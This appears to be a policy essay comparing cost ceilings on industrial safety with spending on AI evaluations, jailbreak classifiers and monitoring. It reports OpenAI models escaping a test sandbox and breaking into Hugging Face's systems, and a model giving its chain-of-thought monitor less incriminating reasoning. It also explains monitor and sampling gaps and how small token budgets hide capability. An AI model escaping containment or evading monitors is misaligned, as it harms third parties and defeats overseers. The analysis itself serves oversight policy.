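The weakness of the Code is the word "adequate". A developer cannot tell in advance how much testing will satisfy the AI Office, and a regulator that suspects a developer of saving money has no figure to cite. A percentage would fix that, but it would introduce the errors that any share cap makes. The Code's rules on elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full ability, offer some help. Evaluators must at least match the skill and resources of the people who might misuse the model, and the Code lists adjusting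 the model's computing budget as one way to do so. Some developers already report doing this. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) mentions flexible limits in tests of hacking and repeated attempts in tests related to weapons.

### How a computing limit changes the result

Evaluators usually stop a model after it has used a set amount of test-time compute, the computation it uses while working on a task. They count this in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the effect of raising this limit. As *More compute, more capability* describes, AISI ran the same models on the same tasks with limits from low to high, and recorded how many tasks the models solved, how reliably they solved them, and how hard the tasks were.

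| What AISI measured | Token limit per task | Effect of the higher limit |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on software tasks | 1m, then 10m | About 25 per cent better |
| Performance on maths and academic questions | 1m, then 5m | About 22 per cent better |
| Length of hacking task that the leading models could do | 2.5m, then 50m | From about 2 hours to 14 |
| The same for one recent model | 2.5m, then 50m | From about 40 minutes to 4 hours |

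The length of a task here is the time a skilled person would need to do it, and a model "can do" tasks of a given length if it succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's hacking tasks only when they had a budget of at least 10m tokens. They needed at least 30m tokens to complete one exercise, a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours.

AISI found that doubling the time a person needs for a task multiplies the tokens a model needs by roughly 1.6 to 2. A low fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the most worrying ones. The finding is based on 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, with a lot of variation between tasks, and AISI has not tested it in other fields.

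The effects of a cost ceiling are harder to see in evaluation than in most safety measures. Anybody can see that a road has no sidewalk, but a limited evaluation still produces a score, which can be falsely reassuring. METR's template, for example, includes a risk level for models that can solve eight-hour hacking tasks 50 per cent of the time. On AISI's stricter measure, which requires 80 per cent success, the leading models would be far below eight hours with the small budget and well above it with the large one. A developer could therefore keep a model out of a higher risk level, perhaps unintentionally, by testing it with a small budget.

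This also affects which cheap tests make good screens. HonestCyberEval saves money by making the task easier, so failure is informative. Failure provides very little information when a test saves money by stopping the model early, because that makes the task harder.

More computation doesn't always improve a model's results. On a set of healthcare questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks the gains are largest where a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program it has written. A low limit may therefore do little harm in some subjects. But newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones, so if a regulator fixed a limit today, evaluations would probably miss more of what each new generation can do.

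#### What a higher limit costs

Suppose tokens cost $5 per million, and an evaluator gives a model five attempts at each of 100 tasks.

| Tokens per attempt | Cost of one attempt | Cost of the whole evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5m | $12.50 | $6,250 |
| 50m | $250 | $125,000 |
| 1bn | $5,000 | $2.5m |

AISI mentions an extreme case in which a recent model used a billion tokens to rebuild an existing program, a job that would have taken an engineer weeks. At that level, computation would no longer be a minor cost, and it would exceed a cap set at 2 per cent of a $100m training run.

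The evaluator pays for 500 attempts, while a criminal may need to succeed only once. A limit of 2.5m tokens would be hard to defend if a criminal can buy twenty times as many for $250. The Code asks evaluators to match the resources of plausible attackers, which gives them a reason, based on the risk, to stop at some point.

AISI is working on another stopping point, which it calls a "minimum informative budget". The evaluator raises the spending limit only until the model stops solving harder tasks. This would be cheap for the healthcare questions but might be very expensive for hacking, because the latest models did even better with more than 100m tokens. AISI is also trying to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. If that works, a fairly low spending limit could become much easier to defend.

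### Deadlines

A deadline sets a ceiling on an evaluation in days instead of money. It can also limit how much computation the evaluation uses, because a model working through one long task has to take its steps in order, and extra machines cannot do them all at once.

OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) introduced a plan for a federal law in June. The plan's full text, which Khan reprints, would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release, once CAISI had the expertise and staff to do it. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block the release. Congress would set a deadline for the evaluation, and if CAISI missed it for lack of staff, hardware or anything else, the developer could release the model "without penalty".

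There is a fair argument for giving CAISI a deadline. Developers don't control the agency's budget, and if it were overworked, it could hold up a useful model for months. A fixed date also lets a company plan its release.

Khan objects that the rule would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. Suppose an evaluation takes 20 business days, the deadline is 30, and CAISI can evaluate only one model at a time. If three developers submitted models in the same week, CAISI would finish the first on day 20, the second on day 40 and the third on day 60. The second and third could go on sale before CAISI had finished testing them, even though neither the developers nor CAISI had judged them safer than the first.

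Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. With 15 extra days, CAISI could finish the second model but not the third. More staff would help with both, and a draft bill in the House of Representatives implies funding of about $100m a year. That is more than IFP's estimate of $84m, but the estimate was for CAISI's existing tasks, which don't include testing every leading model against a deadline.

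A deadline also gives developers a way to avoid scrutiny. A company could submit its model when CAISI was busy, or be slow to provide access and answer questions. Congress could prevent some of this by counting the time only from when CAISI had working access to the model. It could also make permission depend on the lighter tests, so that a model that had shown worrying abilities would have to wait for the full evaluation.

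Under OpenAI's plan, even after a finished evaluation, the developer could publish CAISI's findings, explain its response and release the model anyway. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a stricter system in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its evaluation. A missed deadline would matter more under that system because it would remove a test that could have stopped the release.

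## The cost of AI monitoring and safeguards

A developer can finish an evaluation before it releases a model, but it has to pay for monitoring as long as people use the model. Suppose a model costs $10m a month to run and monitoring adds 20 per cent, or $2m a month. After three months, the monitoring has cost as much as a thorough $6m evaluation. If use of the model triples, the monthly cost of monitoring triples too.

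The cost of monitoring and safeguards grows with use, so a share cap is less arbitrary here than it is for roads. The natural base for the cap is inference compute, the computation a developer uses to run the model. More use increases both this base and the chances for misuse. The base still matches the risk only roughly, since a company that writes children's stories can use as much computation as one that designs proteins.

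A developer can also save money by checking only a sample of sessions. If it checks a random 10 per cent, it has a 10 per cent chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in one session, and a 65 per cent chance of seeing at least one case of a behaviour that occurs in ten. Sampling can therefore detect repeated misbehaviour at low cost, but it will probably miss a single disastrous act. It is also unsuitable for a safeguard that blocks harmful replies, because the safeguard can only block replies it checks.

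### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic guards its Claude models with classifiers, which are models that detect harmful conversations. They screen mainly for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described a pair, one for users' requests and one for Claude's replies. The second checks each reply as Claude writes it, so users can start reading before the whole reply has been checked.

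In tests, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model to answer questions it should refuse) succeeded 86 per cent of the time without the classifiers and 4.4 per cent with them. The classifiers increased inference compute by 23.7 per cent. A year later, Anthropic estimated in *Next generation constitutional classifiers* that a new version would add about 1 per cent.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, first replaced the pair of classifiers with a single "exchange" classifier, which reads each reply together with the request. It had fewer than half as many serious weaknesses but cost 50 per cent more. They then reduced its cost in two steps. The overheads in the table's third column are rough conversions, based on the assumption that the original pair in their comparison also had an overhead of 23.7 per cent.

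| System | Computing cost (original pair = 100) | Approximate overhead | Serious weaknesses per million test queries | Refusals per 100,000 real requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 100 | 24 per cent | 18.7 | 73 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 36 per cent | 8.9 | 38 |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 7 per cent | 8.8 | 36 |
| Two-stage system with a probe | 3.5 | 0.8 per cent | 5.1 | 50 |

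The savings came largely from running the strong classifier on only about a tenth of conversations. A weaker classifier, which cost a third as much per conversation, screened every conversation and selected that tenth. If the strong classifier cost 1 unit per conversation, the two-stage system cost about 0.43 units on average (0.33 + 0.1).

The last version replaced the weaker classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that Claude has already computed while writing. For a pair of open models from Google, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a probe needs about 0.4m calculations per token, compared with 8bn for a small separate classifier. The probe passed 5.5 per cent of traffic on to the stronger classifier, for an average cost of about 0.055 units, an eighth of the earlier figure. Newer models and ordinary engineering also helped reduce the cost.

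As with tiered evaluations, the strong classifier never checks anything the screen misses. Even so, after about 1,700 hours, testers had found fewer serious weaknesses in the final version than in any of the others. The discovery rates are based on very small counts (13 for the original pair, then two, five and one for the other three versions), so the ranking of those three looks unreliable, although the improvement on the original pair looks solid.

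The figures of 23.7 per cent and 1 per cent are also percentages of different models' running costs. Anthropic measured the first on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and estimated the second for Claude Opus 4, a larger model. If a classifier costs $1 per thousand conversations, it adds 25 per cent to the cost of a model that runs them for $4 and 5 per cent to the cost of one that runs them for $20. Even if Opus cost five times as much to run as Sonnet, the new version would add only about 5 per cent to Sonnet's running cost, so the classifier's cost did fall substantially.

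### A 20 per cent cap on the classifiers

On these figures, a developer subject to a 20 per cent cap could have left out the 2025 classifiers but would have had to use the 2026 ones. Whether the cap would have led to the cheaper version sooner depends on whether the developer already wanted classifiers.

Suppose a reluctant developer spends $100m a year on inference and wants to pay as little as possible for safeguards.

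| Overhead of the best available classifier | What the developer pays under a 20 per cent cap | What it pays with no cap |
|---|---|---|
| 23.7 per cent | Nothing | $23.7m |
| 19 per cent | $19m | $19m |
| 1 per cent | $1m | $1m |

With no cap, this developer saves $4.7m by reducing the overhead to 19 per cent, and $22.7m by reducing it to 1 per cent. Under the cap, reducing it to 19 per cent would cost the developer $19m, because it would no longer be excused from running the classifier. Even at 1 per cent, running the classifier would cost more than being excused. The cap would remove the developer's financial reason to look for a cheaper classifier, and might give it a reason to avoid finding one.

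Anthropic was not reluctant. It began using the classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a computer chip. For a willing developer a cap could serve as a target, but Anthropic already had a reason to economise, because a company that cuts its overhead has more computation to sell. Cunningham and colleagues wrote that the cost and refusals of the 2025 version had "limited the deployment viability" of the system. (Sharma and colleagues had presented the same figures as evidence that it was viable.)

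A cap might also have stopped the work before it was finished. The exchange classifier's overhead would have been about 36 per cent, so a manager who applied a 20 per cent limit to every design would probably have cancelled it. A cap on deployed safeguards would still allow research on expensive ones, but companies do more research on things they expect to use. The team also trained its probe on judgements from a large, expensive classifier, but it got similar results with other labels, so that classifier was convenient but perhaps not essential.

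Wisconsin's version of the cap, which required road builders to spend up to the limit, would have worked better. It would have required Anthropic to spend 20 per cent, enough to screen about 84 per cent of traffic with the 2025 classifiers. A developer would still save money whenever it found a cheaper method. British railways also replaced an expensive safeguard with a cheaper one, but the replacement protected less than the original, whereas Anthropic's appears to protect more.

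### Requests refused by mistake

A cap on a safeguard's computation does not limit how many harmless requests it refuses. Sharma and colleagues' early prototype refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Anthropic's website, which would have made Claude useless. Their improved version refused 0.38 percentage points more than Claude did without classifiers, or about 19 extra conversations in a sample of 5,000. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, so it affects chemists more than other users.

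In Cunningham and colleagues' like-for-like comparison, the refusal rate fell by about a third, from 0.073 to 0.050 per cent. At 10m requests a day, refusals would fall from 7,300 to 5,000. The two intermediate designs had even lower refusal rates. Anthropic advertises an 87 per cent fall, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent, but those two figures come from different tests.

Developers already limit how often their safeguards wrongly refuse requests. Sharma and colleagues adjusted their classifiers to catch as many jailbreaks as possible while keeping wrong refusals below set rates. On one public collection of longer conversations, for instance, the classifiers could raise the refusal rate by no more than 0.5 percentage points. Cunningham and colleagues set most of their systems to refuse 0.1 per cent of a similar collection.

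This limit works like a fixed budget, except that it caps refusals instead of dollars. Nobody calculated how much harm an extra refusal would prevent, so the limit could easily be too strict or too loose. One clear advantage over the road rules is that engineers who can't meet the limit have to improve the classifier or make it less sensitive, whereas a road agency that exceeds its limit may leave out the sidewalk.

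### What OpenAI monitored

Monitoring a model's own behaviour can cost much more than screening conversations about weapons. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent of the inference compute it covers. Under a 20 per cent cost cap, a small change in how that share is calculated would determine whether OpenAI had to do the monitoring.

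Like Anthropic's, the system uses cheap detectors to check every token and pass anything suspicious to more expensive automated investigators. The investigators read the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, to look for things like data theft, unauthorised access and attempts to defeat safeguards.

OpenAI says that the cost varies a lot between workloads. That is a problem for a cap, because the cost of a staged system depends on how many sessions look suspicious. Suppose the cheap detectors cost 2 per cent as much as the compute they cover, and investigating a suspicious session costs twice as much as running it. Monitoring then costs 12 per cent in total for a workload where 5 per cent of sessions look suspicious, and 32 per cent for one where 15 per cent do. A 20 per cent cap on each workload would let the developer stop monitoring the one with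 more suspicious sessions.

#### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI expanded its monitoring after an incident in July 2026. During internal tests of hacking ability, its models got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI wrote that it had mostly monitored the chain of thought when its staff used models for coding, rather than in research workloads such as these tests. Its account earlier that month also included its most advanced training runs. The company had considered the monitored workloads the highest-risk ones, so it explained the limited coverage by risk, not cost.

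OpenAI had also turned off the safeguards that block hacking requests, because they would have hidden what the models could do. That reason doesn't apply to monitoring a test, which can be done without blocking anything.

The company has since extended its coverage in stages.

| When | What OpenAI monitors |
|---|---|
| Before the incident | Mainly internal coding and the most advanced training runs |
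| By 18 August 2026 | All reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| From 7 August 2026 | All other use of tools by a newer model, Astra, in its internal work |
| From 3 September 2026 | All use of tools by Astra in its external deployment |
| Goal | Every workload in which a model has access to tools |

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the September extension as having a "significant compute cost" but gives no figure. Another way to limit the cost is to select workloads by whether the model has access to tools, such as a web browser or a way to run code. This is better than using a percentage, because a model with tools can do more damage than one that only writes text.

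OpenAI claims that its present system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. The company made this claim after studying the incident, so it had the benefit of hindsight. If the claim is right, the main problem was that OpenAI's monitoring didn't cover these tests, and covering them would have added perhaps a fifth to the computation they used. After the break-in, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, which presumably cost far more than the monitoring would have.

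Even with better coverage, a model could continue for about an hour after OpenAI's monitors detect a possible serious problem. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detection. For the most serious alerts, staff then have up to 30 more minutes to establish that it is a false alarm before they are supposed to pause the work. OpenAI has been working on a way to stop evaluations automatically if nobody responds to an alert.

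The benefit of a monitor can also shrink while its cost stays the same. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, so a monitor that reads the chain of thought may catch less. A developer that applied a ratio test only when it installed the monitor could keep paying for a system that had become much less useful.

### Promises to spend a minimum

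Some companies and researchers have proposed spending floors for AI safety instead of ceilings. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged that, over four years, it would devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received close to that share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. The company broke up the team that month after both its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, said publicly that the team had been struggling for computing power.

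Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, the promised amount would have become a smaller share of its computing power over time, because it was set at 20 per cent of what the company had in July 2023. If the company's computing power tripled every year, that amount would be about 2 per cent of the total two years later. The pledge also had no timetable within the four years, so OpenAI could have delayed providing most of the computing power without clearly breaking its word.

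In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Research budgets grow with the company, so safety spending would grow too, unlike a share of a fixed base. But "safety and ethical use" is broad enough that a company could get much of the way to a third by relabelling ordinary work.

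Current spending on safety appears to be well below a third, at least in computing power. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 per cent of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). One week may not be typical, and the figure leaves out salaries, which could matter a good deal if safety research relies more on people and less on chips than other research does. Anthropic published the estimate as part of *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that developers regularly disclose how they divide their computing power. Regular disclosure would make any floor on safety spending easier to enforce.

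OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said in September that the company had moved 5 to 10 per cent of its computing resources from training new models to safety work, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic and OpenAI Redirect Resources to AI Safety Amid Revenue Losses*. Because the earlier share is not public, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI has now reached the 20 per cent it promised in 2023.

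In a more recent proposal, *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, posted on the forum LessWrong, ptd (2026) suggests that companies commit 25 per cent of their compute to safety once models reach 205 on an index of AI capability. Astra scores 169 on this index. Tying the floor to capability makes sense because capability is more closely related to the risk than a company's budget is.

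The figure of 25 per cent has a weaker basis. ptd took it from a claim that safety accounts for 20 to 30 per cent of the capital cost of nuclear plants. Even if that is accurate, the share results from many separate decisions about particular hazards. British regulators don't ask what share of a reactor's price goes on safety, and spending 25 per cent wouldn't guarantee that a plant had every essential pump.

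One objection to any floor on safety spending is that a company has to commit the money before anyone knows which research will work. But Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, used an economic model and found that committing to a constant share in advance costs little unless the safety work also makes models more capable. Some safety work probably has that effect.

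Gan also examined where the computing power for safety work should come from. Taking it from customers reduces their service without delaying new capabilities, while taking it from capability research delays those capabilities and gives safety researchers more time. In the main version of the model, moving computing power from customers to safety early on cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the starting risk is lower. The starting risks are assumptions, so the results are better for comparing policies than for prediction.

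### Competition and the case for a ceiling

The main argument for a ceiling is that a careful developer may lose business to a careless one. If a model costs $10 to run for a job, monitoring that adds 20 per cent raises the cost to $12, and a rival that doesn't monitor can charge less. Users might then switch to the less safe product, in which case the money spent on monitoring would have protected nobody.

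But this is a better argument for making everyone monitor than for letting everyone stop at 20 per cent. If all developers have the same duty to monitor, none of them gains by neglecting it, at least within one country. The argument also depends on the size of the overhead. At 1 per cent, the job costs $10.10, an increase few customers would notice.

Users may also face higher prices, slower replies or unnecessary refusals. OpenAI says it will not bill customers for its monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Either shareholders pay for it now or customers pay later. A cost ceiling would limit that expense, but users annoyed by refusals would benefit more from a limit on refusals.

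Smaller developers have a stronger case against the cost of monitoring. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* argues that a 20 per cent overhead will squeeze margins and make it harder for new companies to build the most advanced models. The main difficulty is the cost of developing the monitor, since 20 per cent of a small inference bill is a small amount. If development costs $5m, it adds 0.5 per cent to an inference bill of $1bn and 50 per cent to a bill of $10m.

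A share cap that counted development costs would therefore excuse mostly small companies. Lowering those costs would be better. Anthropic has published how its probes work, and some classifiers are openly available, so a new company doesn't have to invent its own. Governments could also pay to develop shared classifiers.

#### A limit set by competitors

Competition has already led Anthropic to limit one of its safety commitments. The company used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under a policy in force since 24 February 2026, that promise no longer applies when Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported at the time.

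This cost ceiling is unusual because it depends on Anthropic's lead over its competitors, not on the size of the project or the risk. The same model with the same missing safeguards might justify a pause when Anthropic is a year ahead but not when it is a month ahead. The reasoning is that a pause does little good if a less careful company takes the lead in the meantime. That could well be true for any one company, but if three companies are a month apart and all have this policy, none of them will pause, even if all three would prefer to. The commitment is also weakest in a close race, when companies have the most reason to cut corners.

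Anthropic has since done more than this policy seems to require. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it was delaying the training of its next model (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The delay will last at least six weeks, from November to January, so that Anthropic can improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up the model). Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

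*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei describing a six-week pause as very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Such a pause would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. If the race is that close, Anthropic presumably had no significant lead, and its policy would have let it continue training.

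The delay is evidence against the claim that competition makes expensive precautions impossible. It is weaker evidence that companies will keep taking such precautions voluntarily, because companies' positions change quickly. Only three months earlier, The Next Web had reported that Anthropic said it did not need to slow down.

Amodei now wants legislation that would require risk assessments and independent tests for all frontier models and let regulators block training that is too dangerous. Such a law in the United States would stop companies there from gaining an advantage by skipping the tests. It would not bind Chinese developers, whose models Amodei estimates are at most 6 to 12 months behind.

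## What the cases share and where they differ

Nobody appears to have counted the deaths that any industrial cost ceiling has caused or prevented. The best evidence comes from a few accidents that a safety measure might have prevented had it been in place.

| Case | Kind of rule | Base or measure of benefit | Who decides | Exceptions recorded? | Limit advisory? | Evidence on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
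| US federal road policy | Share cap of 20 per cent | Cost of the larger project | Senior manager at the road agency | Yes | Yes | Cost figures, none on injuries |
| Wisconsin roads, 2011–15 | Share cap of 20 per cent, with a duty to spend up to it | Estimated construction cost | State transport secretary or a deputy | Yes | No | Cost figures, none on injuries |
| British nuclear sites | Gross disproportion | Expected harm prevented | Operator, with ONR checking | Operator must justify a refusal | The duty is binding, the factor is a rule of thumb | Examples of waste, no count of accidents prevented |
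| British train protection, 1995 | Ratio test | Deaths prevented, without the largest accidents | Transport secretary | Yes, in Parliament | No fixed factor | Two later collisions, 38 deaths |
| US train control, 2008 | No ceiling | Safety benefit, estimated after Congress had decided | Congress | No cost exception | No limit | Too early to measure |
| US nuclear backfits | Ratio test, plus a test of substantial benefit | Dose and other harm avoided | NRC | Yes | No, but commissioners can weigh unpriced benefits | None for filtered vents |
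| Texas City refinery | Budget cut of 25 per cent | Earlier spending | BP's executives, then refinery managers | No safety review of the cuts | No, though managers won some money back | 15 deaths, with the role of the cuts in dispute |

A written exception at least lets an outsider see why someone refused a safety measure. At Texas City, investigators had to work out the effect of BP's cost cuts from the company's internal documents, after people had died.

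### Lives saved elsewhere

The main argument for a ceiling is that money spent on a poor safety measure could save more people elsewhere. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995), a Harvard study, collected published estimates for 587 American measures, from aircraft safety to advice on giving up smoking. It calculated what each measure cost per life-year, meaning one extra year of life for one person. The median was $19,000 for medicine, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8m for controlling toxic substances.

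In 1996 Tammy Tengs and John Graham estimated how widely people used each of the 185 measures that had national figures. According to Tengs's summary for the think tank NCPA, these measures cost $21.4bn a year and saved 592,000 life-years. The same money would have saved 1,230,000 life-years if it had gone to the cheapest ones first. Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, reports that Tengs and Graham put the difference at 60,200 lives a year. Graham called the existing spending pattern "statistical murder".

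Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor, argued that some of the money the study proposed moving did not exist. Ninety of the 185 measures were environmental, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had put only 11 of those into effect. Tengs said the study had assumed that only 20 of the 185 were not in use at all, so it must have treated at least 59 of the 79 environmental measures not in force as though firms were at least partly following them. Tengs replied that, according to experts the team had interviewed, firms might have taken some of these measures voluntarily. Heinzerling thought that implausible, because the controls were very expensive and most of the benefit would go to other people.

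She also objected that the study left out non-fatal illness and damage to nature, listed some measures more than once, and discounted future life-years at 5 per cent a year. At that rate, a year of life 30 years away counts for less than a quarter of a year today, which makes preventing cancer look like poor value.

The missing money has a limited effect on the total. Tengs's summary lists $4.11bn of spending on all 139 government regulations in the data. Even if none of that was ever spent, the remaining $17.3bn, spent on the cheapest life-years first, would still save at least 990,000 life-years, against 592,000 at most under the existing pattern. But Heinzerling's criticism seriously weakens the use Graham made of the result. Graham cited it in calls to reform federal regulation, although over half the gain came from medicine and less than 2 per cent from moving money around within the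 EPA. Much of the gain also came from doing more of the cheap measures, which a ceiling on expensive ones doesn't require anyone to do.

Graham (2008), in *Saving Lives Through Administrative Law and Economics*, replied that such a comparison needs both measures already in use, from which money could be moved, and measures not yet in use, on which it could be spent. That's true, but it doesn't answer the complaint that the study had put some measures in the wrong group.

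#### Whether the money moves

In an example from Tengs, phosphorus plants were spending $2.8m a year on limiting radioactive emissions, at $5.4m per life-year. Screening black newborns for sickle cell disease cost $236 per life-year, and hospitals were failing to screen a fifth of them. Moving $45,000 a year from the plants to the hospitals would have gained 192 life-years. But if the government had relaxed the emissions rule, the companies would have kept the $45,000 unless someone made them hand it over.

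Refusing a safety measure can save lives overall even if only part of the savings goes to other safety measures. Suppose a firm drops a $10m measure that would prevent one death, and other measures would prevent a death for every $2m. If the firm spends a fifth of the savings on those, it prevents the same number of deaths. If it spends half, it prevents 2.5 deaths instead of one. If it spends nothing, one more person dies and the owners keep the $10m.

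Money saved on one safety measure is most likely to go to another when one body holds a fixed safety budget, as at Sellafield or Network Rail. Nothing requires this in most private firms, and nobody arranged it when Britain refused automatic train protection. Graham accepts that this may be true under current American law. He proposes "risk trading", in which a firm could ask its regulator to let it replace a required measure with a plan that saves more lives, and the regulator would check that it did. Congress allowed a limited version in 1996, when it let states leave some radon in drinking water if they achieved a larger cut in the cancer risk from radon in indoor air, though Graham says the EPA was slow to act on it. Anyone who takes opportunity cost seriously should prefer risk trading to a simple ceiling, because the firm can avoid one measure only by paying for a better one.

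The size of the budget may not be fixed either. The Center for Global Development thinks that some, but not all, of the money for PEPFAR, the American programme against HIV abroad, was new, so the programme still had opportunity costs. Heinzerling goes further and asks why safety measures should compete only with each other. She suggests that someone deciding whether to see a doctor would be a little crazy to give up walking shoes before considering cable television. A refinery as profitable as Texas City does not have to drop one safety measure to pay for another.

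Refusing a measure could save lives even if nobody decides to spend the savings on safety. Broughel and Viscusi (2017) argue in *Death by Regulation* that beyond a certain cost per life saved, a rule causes more deaths than it prevents, because it lowers people's incomes and lower incomes raise the risk of death. Suppose people spend a tenth of any extra income on their own health and safety, and this spending prevents one death for every $14.2m, the official American value. A rule would then cause more deaths than it prevented only if it cost more than $142m per death prevented. Positive train control, at roughly $100m, would still save lives on balance. Under these invented assumptions, the argument supports a disproportion factor of about 10, the highest John Locke suggested for nuclear power.

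### A share of the budget as a yardstick

A share cap would be easier to defend if safe projects tended to spend a similar share of their budgets on safety. There is some evidence of this in construction. *Optimum Injury and Illness Prevention Costs for U.S. Construction Projects* (Rajendran, Bliss and Klyve, 2017) compared spending with safety records on 93 American projects. It concluded that an injury and illness prevention programme costing 5 to 6 per cent of the total budget ($1m to $1.2m on a $20m project) "may be adequate" to keep injury rates low.

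Budget is a fairly sensible base here, since a bigger budget usually means more people on site and more hours in which somebody can fall. A contractor would probably find the figure useful for checking a draft budget.

 

But the finding is a correlation, and well-run firms may spend more on safety and also have fewer injuries for other reasons. A dangerous job may need far more than 6 per cent. Rajendran and colleagues were also looking for a level of spending that benefits contractors, who bear only part of the cost of an injury.

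Ninety-three projects are enough to study injuries, which are common, but too few to study rare disasters. If each project employed 200 people and 3 in 100 were hurt, there would be 558 injuries to compare. If the chance of a disaster, such as the collapse of a whole building, were 1 in 1,000 per project, there would be a 91 per cent chance that none of the 93 projects had one. Even if 46 of them had spent too little and faced ten times the risk, there would be a 63 per cent chance that none of those 46 had one. The researchers would then probably see no difference between the projects that had spent too little and the rest. Observing about ten such disasters at the lower rate would take 10,000 projects.

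### Rare disasters and a tenfold error

Rare, large losses were a weak point in most of the ratio tests, and British Rail left the worst collisions out altogether.

Forecasts are often poor even when the harm is common. In 1984 the US Department of Transportation predicted that airbags would save 9,000 lives a year, but according to Graham the true figure was about a third of that. He also cites a comparison of forecast and actual benefit-cost ratios for 61 federal rules. The forecast was within 30 per cent of the actual ratio for only 16 rules, too high for 21 and too low for 24, so there was little sign of bias. Somebody could check the results of these rules, and errors are probably larger for accidents that have never happened.

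Suppose a $4m safeguard would prevent an accident that does $1bn of harm. An analyst puts the chance of the accident at 1 in 1,000 over the life of the plant, but that estimate could be ten times too high or too low. The share cap in the table is 20 per cent of a $15m project, or $3m.

| True chance of the accident | Expected harm prevented | Cost divided by benefit | Ratio test, factor 3 | Share cap |
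|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $10m | 0.4 | Required | Excused |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1m | 4 | Excused | Excused |
| 1 in 10,000 | $0.1m | 40 | Excused | Excused |

On a $30m project the cap would be $6m, and it would excuse the firm in none of the three rows.

The share cap gives a stable result only because it ignores the chance of an accident, so the result would be the same even if the accident were certain. If the true chance is 1 in 100, a firm that relies on the cap gives up $10m of protection to save $4m and never learns that it made a mistake. A firm that uses the ratio test can at least see that its result changes at a chance of about 1 in 750, and can ask its engineers whether they think the true chance is higher or lower. The cap does have one advantage, because nobody can change its result by skewing the probability estimate. They would have to skew the cost of the project or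 the safeguard instead.

A ratio test can also work when estimates are very uncertain. Estimates of the benefit of stricter limits on arsenic in American drinking water ran from nothing to $3.8bn a year, against a cost of about $210m. Graham had a researcher give more weight to the more plausible inputs and run the calculation 2,500 times. The average benefit was $382m, or 1.8 times the cost, although the cost exceeded the benefit in 36 per cent of runs. This result depends on assuming that values near the middle of each range are the most plausible, and nobody knows where the middle is for a capability that no AI model has had before.

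### Harm to people outside the project

Somebody who spends 5 per cent of their income on their own safety can reasonably stop there, because they bear the remaining risk themselves. In the industrial cases, the people at risk were pedestrians, passengers, neighbours of reactors, and contractors in trailers, who mostly had no say in the budget. A smaller project budget does not reduce the harm they could suffer.

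This is a strong objection to share caps, but a ratio test protects outsiders only if the analyst counts everything they would lose, including their land in the backup pump example. Heinzerling makes a similar complaint about Tengs and Graham, whose method counted only years of life.

AI is at the far end of this scale because most of the harm falls on strangers to the developer. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the patients may never have heard of the company that made the model. The developer's own losses are therefore a particularly bad guide to how much it should spend on safety.

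### Costs that change after the decision

A decision to reject a safety measure as too expensive depends on its price at the time, which can change. Heinzerling points out that environmental rules aim partly to encourage cheaper technology, so estimates made beforehand tend to be too high. Anthropic's classifiers became much cheaper within a year, but the simpler British train protection system cost far more than planned.

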